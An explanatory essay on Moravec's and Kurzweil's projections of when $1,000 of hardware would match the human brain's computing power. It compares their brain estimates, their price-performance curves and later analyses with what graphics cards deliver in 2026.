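# Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections of when cheap hardware would match the human brain

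## What did Moravec and Kurzweil predict, and how did they measure a brain?

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each tried to forecast the year in which a cheap computer would do as much computing as a human brain. Moravec, an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the 1970s. Kurzweil, an American inventor whose teams built early machines for reading print aloud and recognizing speech, made his from the 1990s onward. Both estimated how many elementary computing steps a brain performs each second, plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought over the years, and extended the curve until about $1,000 would buy that many steps per second. Most of their dates fall in the 2020s.

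These dates are for brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a machine whose speed equals a given estimate for the brain, whether or not any program makes it act like a person. Human-level AI is software that does the range of intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. In a talk from the same period, *The Singularity*, he conceded that the software was the more controversial half of the forecast. He expected the software by 2029, roughly a decade after the hardware.

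Moravec tied the arrival of AI more closely to the arrival of the hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. When Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, pressed him on this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Moravec answered that under current circumstances computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". On that view, knowing when the hardware will arrive helps considerably in predicting when the AI will.

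### Units

The basic unit here is operations per second, the number of elementary computing steps a machine performs each second. Moravec wrote of "instructions" or "ops" and Kurzweil of "calculations per second". These are not strictly identical, but they are close enough to treat as equal in estimates good only to the nearest power of ten. Moravec usually counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so his 100 million MIPS is 10^14 (100 trillion) operations per second.

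Makers of today's AI chips measure speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Manufacturers quote FLOP/s at a stated precision, the number of bits used to store each number, and the same chip is usually faster at lower precision. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, and its doubling time is how long that number takes to double.

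The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg complained in the peer commentary that MIPS depend heavily on the test program and the processor's design, and may be of little use for comparing very different systems. Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a common notation, and that the benchmarks behind his figures for recent machines usually agreed within a factor of two. This answers the complaint for computers but not for the brain, because we can't run benchmarks on it.

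### The dates

Moravec took up the question at Stanford in the early 1970s, frustrated that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to run his stereoscopic vision programs in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first estimated the brain's speed by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second. The machines available to AI researchers did about 10^6. In 1974 he estimated that an Apollo-scale effort could close the gap in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million single-chip computers. Colleagues found the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

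Moravec (1978) gave his reasoning in more detail in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once per millisecond. That makes 40 × 10^12 bits per second, which he put at about a million times the power of a PDP-10. He reached a similar gap from vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one of those operations, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this gap by a factor of about ten, since a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. His price estimate had dropped sharply since 1974. He now expected a million dollars to buy human equivalence in about ten years, assuming computing would become a thousand times cheaper in that time.

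No Apollo-style project for AI took place, and Moravec moved his dates later. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he raised his estimate for the brain to 10^13 and wrote that, if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Readers still disagree about whether the 2010 date was also a forecast of AI. In the 1998 paper and the book *Robot*, he raised the estimate again, to 10^14, but kept the date in the 2020s because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

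Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had predicted in 1988 that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations per second "by about 2020 or 2030", but the sentence usually quoted from the book gives a price of $1,000 by 2030. The book's wording should count for more than a recollection sixteen years later, though the two are compatible. A fall from $10 million before 2010 to $1,000 by 2030 is ten-thousandfold over about twenty years, or tenfold every five, which would put a $10,000 machine around 2025.

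Kurzweil's dates moved less. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and the matching machine at about 2019 or 2020. The price is less clear. A critical blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), quotes a prediction on page 203 of the book of a $4,000 device in 2019, in 1999 dollars. Kurzweil's usual figure was $1,000, which he repeated, with a date of around 2020, in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). He believed that price-performance was doubling every year, so $4,000 in 2019 implies $1,000 in 2021, and the difference in price moves the date by only two years.

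Kurzweil's later texts each give more than one date. In the 2001 essay, he predicted in one passage that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain "around the year 2023", and in another that personal computers would reach that level by around 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he read 2025 off his main chart for ordinary processors, then argued that specialized chips and the idle time of computers on the internet would bring the date forward to about 2020. The book's mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the date as 2023.

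| Year made | Author | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine and price | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | 10^12 | Apollo-scale project, a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| 1976–78 | Moravec | about 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | late 1980s |
| 1988 | Moravec, *Mind Children* | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | before 2010; by 2030 |
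| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | about $1,000 | 2020s |
| 1999 | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 ($4,000 on page 203) | 2019–2020 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 to 2025 |

The brain estimates in the table range from 10^12 to 2 × 10^16, a factor of 20,000. Part of that spread comes from using two quite different ways to measure a brain.

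### Moravec: scaling up from the retina

From the 1980s, Moravec started his estimates with the retina, the thin sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, whose job engineers already knew how to do. The retina is part of the brain, and researchers understand it better than most of the rest. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the rest of the brain through the million fibers of the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each fiber signals a difference in brightness in one small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion). That makes a million detections per image, and the retina seems to handle about ten images a second. In robot vision, Moravec's own field, each detection took about 100 computer instructions.

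1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second

Moravec used the same calculation in *Robot*, as a draft chapter, *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), shows. His figure of 100,000 for the brain's size relative to the retina's is rough. He described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, which makes it at most 0.05 cubic centimeters and the brain at least 30,000 times larger. Kurzweil, retelling the argument in 2005, compared weights, counted only the retina's image-processing layer, and got 75,000. Using either number instead of 100,000 doesn't change the final estimate much.

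The estimate depends more on how the retina is scaled up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* Moravec multiplied by the ratio of neurons and got 10^13. In later work he used the ratio of volumes instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the result was ten times higher. Defending the switch in the peer commentary, he argued that two small neurons require the same material and metabolism as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favor the most computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

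Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he said was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. He was therefore assuming that programmers, or learning programs, would find shortcuts for the rest of the brain as good as the ones programmers had already found for detecting edges and motion.

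Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, using special chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, the near-even match is consistent with the retina calculation.

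This is weak support, because Moravec got the efficiency of 1/30, which nobody had measured, by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was checking. Starting from Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 would have given about 1/7,000, and a brain that evolved for other things might well be that inefficient at chess. The comparison counts somewhat against very low estimates. At Moravec's 1970s figure of 10^12 operations per second, Kasparov's entire brain would have nearly matched Deep Blue at chess with a third of its speed.

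### Kurzweil: counting synapses

Kurzweil's original estimate skips the question of what any part of the brain does and counts its components instead. He assumed that the calculations take place mainly in the connections between neurons. The 2001 essay sets out the multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

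The figure of 200 per second comes from the time a neuron needs to reset after firing, about five milliseconds. It is therefore closer to a maximum rate than an average one, and Kurzweil described his inputs as "conservatively high".

By 2005 Kurzweil had partly adopted Moravec's method. *The Singularity Is Near* collects estimates from brain regions whose function engineers had reproduced in software. Scaling up from the retina gave 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the auditory system, needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which again implies about 10^14 for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum took 10^8, or 10^4 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 for the whole brain.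 Kurzweil took the rough agreement as corroboration. He then chose 10^16, which he called "more conservative", as the amount needed for functional simulation, meaning a program that does what each region does without copying its cells.

He gave a second, much higher figure for simulating every neuron and connection in detail, which he thought might be necessary for copying a particular person's mind. The appendix multiplies it out:

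10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

The last factor covers the complicated ways a neuron's branches combine their inputs. Kurzweil bases all his $1,000 dates on the lower, functional figure. If intelligence depends on the cellular detail, the figure to compare with his price curve is a thousand times higher.

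### Sandberg's objections

Sandberg's comments on the 1998 paper address the weak point of Moravec's method, which is extrapolating from one small tissue to the whole brain. He called the estimates of brain capacity "fairly robust", but he doubted that the retina was a fair sample. The retina is highly optimized, has a stereotyped layout, and must be flat to work. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network and could pack in considerably more computing.

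Sandberg also disputed the factor of 100,000. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger by neuron count. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total was one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this looks like a slip, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total. The new total would be between 10^12 and 10^13, close to what Moravec had published in 1988.

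Sandberg's own alternative estimate was 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure and half of Kurzweil's. The cortex has about 30 billion cells, apparently arranged in columns of around 100 neurons, and Sandberg treated each column as a single unit of thought. That makes roughly 10^8 columns. If each connects to about 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links between columns. At 100 spikes (electrical pulses) per second, those links carry 10^16 signals per second, and counting one instruction per signal gives the estimate.

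Moravec conceded that the retina is untypical, and wrote that he would have used another structure if he had known of one with a convincing software equivalent. But he did not accept that this must bias his estimate in the direction Sandberg claimed. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, evolution may have made it unusually dense in computation, in which case his figure for the brain is too high. Or freedom from those constraints may have allowed better designs elsewhere, in which case it is too low. As for the columns, he rejected counting signals altogether, because the same number of switching events can do very different amounts of useful work depending on how the parts are arranged.

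That last reply has some merit, and it applies equally to Kurzweil's synapse count. But Moravec's method still relies on a single example, with no way to tell how the rest of the brain compares.

### Estimates since

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith examined the question for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than thirty experts. His summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, addresses a slightly different question from Moravec's and Kurzweil's. Carlsmith looked for a computing speed sufficient to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software, because he thought "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" was too ambiguous to estimate. If the only bridge over a river is made of steel, he suggested, there is no obvious number of bricks it is "equivalent" to, but one can still work out how many bricks would be enough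 to build a bridge.

The method Carlsmith trusted most is a more careful version of Kurzweil's count. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, hundreds of times below Kurzweil's 200. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations per signal, he estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought that learning and the simpler models of when a neuron fires would plausibly fit within the same range.

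Carlsmith was more critical of Moravec's retina estimate. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates moving objects, adapts to changes in lighting, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Estimates based on neural networks trained to predict the retina's output ranged from 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and the top of that range equals Moravec's figure for the entire brain. Scaling from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty, because the multiplier ranges from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With those multipliers, Moravec's retina figure yields 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the neural network estimates yield 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gave the higher numbers little weight, partly because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

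Carlsmith also considered a physical limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do no more than about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s. The brain doesn't have to work by such operations, so this isn't a strict ceiling, but several of the experts were confident that the requirement is far below it. Overall, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

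Kurzweil later lowered his estimate to 10^14 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), a two-hundredth of his 1999 figure and the same as Moravec's from 1998. Every estimate in the table from 1988 onward falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, so neither man's figures look unreasonable. This agreement is weak evidence for them, though, because the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. Neuroscientists still cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal, and they don't know enough about what most circuits do to say which details a program could leave out.

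How much this matters for the dates depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that even a thousandfold error in his brain estimate would shift his date by only about eight years, since he expected progress to keep accelerating. If price-performance instead doubles steadily every year, going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other moves the date by about thirteen years, or almost twenty-seven if it doubles every two years.

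## How did they project the price of computing, and what has $1,000 bought since?

### Moravec's price chart

For his 1998 paper, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 would have bought from each of about 150 machines, dating from 1900 to 1997. The oldest were mechanical calculators, which by 1940 had made calculation a thousand times faster than by hand. Electronic computers improved much faster. From 1940 to 1980, the computing available at a given cost grew a millionfold, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, summarized the curve as a thousandfold gain every 20 years, and more recently every 10.

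He attributed the speedup to competition. As microcomputers reached a mass market in the 1980s, the time to bring out a new generation of computer fell from two years to less than nine months. The points on his chart are also closer together in the 1990s, probably because buyers abandoned poor-value machines sooner.

Moravec answered engineers' repeated warnings that chips were near their limits by pointing to the industry's record. In the mid-1970s a chip held about ten thousand components, with details approaching 3 micrometers across. That was barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them, and many engineers wrote that progress would soon end. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and improved insulation, and progress sped up. According to Moravec, the solutions had been in research laboratories for years, but engineers busy perfecting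 the existing process hadn't noticed them.

He thought the same of new warnings in 1996 about billion-dollar factories and transistors so small that electrons would leak out of them. He argued that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller quantities, and that companies built the expensive ones because competition forced them to. As a way past the physical limit, he pointed to single-electron transistors and quantum dots, experimental switches that work better as they shrink.

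Moravec was right that the warnings were premature, but he wrongly expected quantum components to start replacing ordinary transistors within about a decade. Chipmakers instead kept shrinking and reshaping ordinary transistors, and NVIDIA reports 45.6 billion of them on one chip in its 2025 graphics cards. Progress had continued past earlier obstacles, which was a good reason to expect more of it but doesn't show how fast it would be, and his date depends heavily on that speed.

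In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) judged that 1999 personal computers were a million times too weak to do the job of a human brain. Closing that gap takes almost exactly 20 doublings of computing power, so each of his three doubling times gives a different date for matching the brain.

| Doubling time | When Moravec observed it | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | late 1990s | 2019 |
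| 18 months | 1980s | 2029 |
| 24 months | 1940s to 1970s | 2039 |

Moravec wrote that "two or three decades more at the present pace" would be enough, which allows for dates later than the 2019 that a 12-month doubling implies. The millionfold increase he cited was also somewhat high. By his account, 1,000 MIPS was just appearing in high-end personal computers in 2000, which left a 100,000-fold gap. Closing it would take about 17 doublings, which makes the projected dates two to six years earlier.

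In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that a thousandfold error in his brain estimate would move the date by only 20 years. This is correct if computing power doubles every two years, since a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. But an error in the doubling time can matter just as much, because the choice between 12 and 24 months also moves the date by 20 years.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

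Moravec saw a hint in his chart that doubling times would keep shrinking. Kurzweil generalized this into the law of accelerating returns. He argued that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, and that the rate of improvement itself rises.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* derives this from a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

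V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V = c1 × c2 × W

The solution is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then added the resources that society spends on computing, N, which also grow exponentially, as c3 × e^(c4 × t). If knowledge grows in proportion to both computing power and resources, then

dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1 × c2 × c3 × e^(c4 × t) × W

and W grows as exp[(c1 × c2 × c3 / c4) × e^(c4 × t)]. This is a double exponential, because the exponent is itself growing exponentially. The doubling time keeps getting shorter.

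The result depends on the assumption that knowledge never gets harder to add. If each advance instead makes the next one somewhat harder, so that progress is proportional to W raised to some power less than one, the same growing resources eventually produce only ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil considered powers greater than one, which send W to infinity at a finite date, but not powers below one. He called his assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects, but that doesn't establish how much effort each new innovation takes.

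He fitted a curve of this kind to twentieth-century machines, with S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, which gives about one calculation a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling time implied by the formula falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over two years in 1950, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

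For 2023, raising 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, to the power 1.23 gives 4.505. Multiplying that by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03. So $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a brain. The same steps for 2026 give 17.04, or about 10^17, ten times as much. Kurzweil also used the curve to predict that one cent would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049.

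Kurzweil's own later data fall well short of his curve. His formula predicted that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reported growth of about 11,200 times per inflation-adjusted dollar since the 2005 book came out, which leaves the curve about twenty times too high after 18 years. The reported growth amounts to a doubling about every 16 months. That is slower than the one-year doubling he had described as current in 2005, even though his theory predicted that the pace would quicken.

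Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that "we have kept on schedule". That claim is easier to defend with his newer brain estimate of 10^14. The new estimate is a hundred times lower than the one he used in 2005, which more than makes up for a twentyfold shortfall in hardware.

### The supercomputer forecast

Moravec's 1988 forecast of a $10 million supercomputer performing 10^13 operations per second before 2010 came true early. Moravec later noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10^13 operations per second. He dated this to 2004, but the machine was already third on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers in November 2003. That ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than AI programs normally need, so it was a demanding test of the forecast.

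His forecast based on the larger estimate of 10^14 was just as accurate. In 1998 he wrote that the biggest supercomputers a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match a brain, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15.

### What $1,000 buys in late 2026

A graphics card is the cheapest way to buy a lot of computing power. It is a circuit board designed for video games, and its chip does thousands of calculations at once. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 had a list price of $999. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs* lists its speed at each precision, and NVIDIA's technical description lists the same figures for the cheaper RTX 5070. In *Grab this RTX 5070 for just $799*, Kampman (2026) found that $799 was the week's lowest price for the RTX 5070 on November 29, 2026.

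| Precision | RTX 5080, $999 list price (operations per second) | RTX 5070, $799 in late November 2026 (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 3.1 × 10^13 |
| 16-bit | 1.1 to 2.3 × 10^14 | 0.6 to 1.2 × 10^14 |
| 8-bit | 2.3 to 4.5 × 10^14 | 1.2 to 2.5 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | 4.9 × 10^14 |

The speeds in the table are peak rates. Where the table shows a range, the speed depends on how precisely the chip keeps its running totals. The rates leave out sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed by skipping zeros when a program's numbers contain enough of them in the right pattern. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* page includes that doubling in its advertised 1,801 trillion operations per second.

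The RTX 5080 now sells for well above its list price. In late October, Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* that the card cost twice its list price. A month later, the best offer in Kampman (2026), *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*, was still 80 percent above it. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found that prices rose 35 percent in three months. Bendle (2026) attributed the high prices to a lack of sales and the rising cost of video memory in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*.

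The RTX 5070 Ti, the model between these two cards, shows the size of the reversal. It cost $729 in the 2025 Black Friday sales, according to Tom's Guide's *GPU price hikes are coming in 2026*. A year later, the best deal Kampman (2026) could find was $1,199, as reported in *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti*. A dollar therefore bought about 40 percent less computing on that card in November 2026 than a year earlier. One bad year doesn't end a century-long trend, but it is enough to delay a date that was already close.

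Even at these prices, $1,000 easily buys 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. The RTX 3070, which went on sale in 2020 for $499, does 2 × 10^13 at 32-bit precision. By the 1988 estimate, then, the forecast of a $1,000 brain-equivalent by 2030 came true about a decade early.

Whether the RTX 5070 and RTX 5080 reach 10^14, the figure Moravec adopted in 1998 and Kurzweil in 2024, depends on precision. At 32 bits, the 5070 reaches about a third of it and the 5080 a little over half. At 16 bits, the 5080 exceeds it and the 5070 is close to it. At 8 or 4 bits, both cards exceed it.

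It isn't obvious which row to use. AI programs rarely need 32 bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts 32-bit speeds, notes that AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Moravec allowed only one byte, or 8 bits, for the strength of each synapse. But his MIPS measured general-purpose computers, which can run any program, and the high speeds at 16 bits and below come from tensor cores, circuits specialized for multiplying grids of numbers. Moravec made this distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 for anything else. By his standard, the 32-bit row is the fairest comparison, and on that row the hardware has not quite reached his estimate for the brain. The lower-precision rows are more relevant to current AI programs, which spend most of their time on the operations that tensor cores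 perform.

Adjusting for inflation helps Moravec's projection, because his $1,000 in 1998 is worth roughly $2,000 today, enough to buy an RTX 5080 at its current price. But his chart used the prices of whole computers, so the $2,000 would also have to cover the rest of the machine.

A thousand dollars still does not buy Kurzweil's 10^16 at any precision. At its list price, the RTX 5080 falls short by a factor of 11 at 4 bits and almost 180 at 32 bits. It falls short of the 10^17 that his formula gives for 2026 by a factor of about 120 at 4 bits and 2,000 at 32 bits.

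### How fast the price is falling now

*Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, is the most recent measurement of the trend. It combines sales and price estimates for 24 kinds of AI chip bought between 2023 and 2025. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers the chip handles, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as an improvement. By this measure, the performance that an average dollar bought grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). It barely changed until mid-2024, then grew at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newest generation of chips. The data end before the price increases of 2026.

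An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics chips, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Both studies point to a slower pace than Moravec measured in the late 1990s, and neither fits a doubling time now below a year.

Moravec's own starting points give a similar answer. He put an ordinary personal computer of 1999 at about 100 MIPS and a high-end one of 2000 at 1,000 MIPS. To get from those figures to the 32-bit speeds that $1,000 buys in 2026, speed had to double every 17 to 20 months. That is close to the pace he found for the 1980s, so his date of "before 2030" still looks reasonable. The 2019 date implied by a 12-month doubling was much too early.

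If the computing speed that $1,000 buys doubles every 1.7 years, starting from the RTX 5070's price in November 2026, it would reach 10^14 operations per second at 32 bits in early 2029. It would reach Kurzweil's 10^16 between 2034 (at 4 bits) and 2040 (at 32 bits). These dates may be too early for home computers, because Epoch AI's figures come from data-center chips and consumer cards have improved more slowly. In NVIDIA's comparison, the RTX 5070 of 2025 is only about one and a half times as fast as the RTX 3070 of 2020 at both 32 and 8 bits. The newer card's biggest advance is support for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which runs at twice its 8-bit speed.

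### Memory

Programs also need memory, and $1,000 buys far less of it than Moravec estimated the human brain has. Assuming one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, he put its memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Since he had estimated its speed at 100 million MIPS, the brain seemed to have about one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio computers had kept since the 1940s. This encouraged him, but the match is less impressive than it looks because one byte per synapse was a guess.

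The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 6,250 of them to hold 100 terabytes. They would cost $6.2 million at list price or $11.2 million at the late-November price. For 100 terabytes to fit within $1,000, memory would have to cost $10 a terabyte. Large hard disks came within about a factor of two of that price before the recent shortages, but reading a full one takes most of a day, whereas Moravec's ratio assumes a machine that can run through its entire memory in about a second.

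Graphics cards no longer come close to that ratio. The RTX 5080 does about 3,500 32-bit operations per second for every byte of memory. Moravec noted that specialized machines such as video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, but he didn't expect memory in general to lag so far behind. In 2000 he predicted that 100 billion bits of memory, or 12.5 gigabytes, would be standard in computers within five years. Most personal computers in 2005 had a gigabyte or less, and even the RTX 5070 has only 12 gigabytes.

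Memory speed matters as well as size. The RTX 5080 can read 960 gigabytes per second. If a program had to fetch a one-byte synapse from memory for every signal, the card could handle at most about 10^12 signals per second, however fast its arithmetic. Carlsmith estimated that the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15. Chips reach their peak speeds only when a program reuses each number many times after fetching it, and a program that copied the brain synapse by synapse would struggle to do that.

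Moravec did not intend to copy the brain that way. His speed estimate relies on programming shortcuts, but his memory estimate counts every synapse. If programmers can find shortcuts for storage too, 100 terabytes is too high. The size of that error is even harder to estimate than for speed, because Moravec had no equivalent of the retina for memory, tissue whose stored knowledge engineers had already reproduced in a known number of bytes.

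## Why did cheap mean cheaper than a person, and how do the costs compare now?

### Why $1,000?

Moravec and Kurzweil both measured progress by what $1,000 would buy, but only Moravec tied that sum to the cost of a person. He expected supercomputers to match a brain by about 2008, but he didn't expect anyone to use them to imitate a person, because each would cost tens of millions of dollars. Scientists needed supercomputers for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could do, while millions of people were already available to do human work. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one "ersatz-human". He thought humanlike machines would be worth building only once they were cheaper than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000".

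Moravec gave no calculation for the $1,000 figure, and his use of the word "say" suggests he meant it loosely. His price chart already used $1,000 as its unit. A low figure also suited the product he had in mind, a robot that would need an expensive body as well as its own onboard computer. Kurzweil used $1,000, roughly the price of a personal computer, as a fixed unit of hardware and rarely compared it with wages.

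Moravec's argument conflates the cost of developing a humanlike machine with the cost of using one, though he distinguished them elsewhere in the same paper. He noted that companies trained speech programs over months or years and then sold copies that worked from the first day. He expected robot makers to do the same, training on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot. By that reasoning, a machine far too expensive to replace a worker could still be worth buying to develop the software.

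### Would anyone pay more?

David Villa made a similar point in the peer commentary where Hanson had questioned Moravec. He thought it would be worth spending $20 million just to prove that a machine could have human-level intelligence, which the physicist Roger Penrose and others doubted. Governments spent far more on testing theories of particle physics. And if a $20 million machine came close to human level, one for $30 or $40 million might go beyond it and could help design cheaper and better machines.

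Moravec replied that atomic physics had also been short of money until the atomic bomb, and that hardly anyone expected anything comparable from AI. He thought a serious attempt would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, since buying a supercomputer "creates the need to keep it fed". Governments had spent heavily on AI in the 1960s, for translation and managing nuclear war, when computers were much too weak for the money to help. Computing power also grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to money, so a crash program might bring AI just a few years sooner. He hoped instead that a mass market for robots would attract more investment than any government could provide.

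The private investment did come, mostly for language models rather than robots. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. Villa was right that people would pay enormous sums before the price of an artificial worker fell to $1,000. But they invested only once AI products looked likely to earn the money back, which fits Moravec's explanation of why nobody was paying in 1998.

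### Moravec's cost model

Hanson asked whether, if computer power set the pace of AI, it would make sense to fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec estimated that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites to the remaining 1 percent would have put those researchers about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, the plan would still have sped up progress, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much.

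Moravec then wrote down a simple model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. In year 1 the workstation does 100 MIPS, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times more. The cost of computing halves every year, so an ordinary workstation reaches that speed after about 20 years. Buying a machine twice as expensive saves one year.

| Researchers | Computing per researcher, per year | Year in which the hardware suffices |
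|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Moravec divided only the computing budget among the ten researchers and forgot to include the salaries saved. Including them would give each researcher almost $20 million and bring the date forward by another year.

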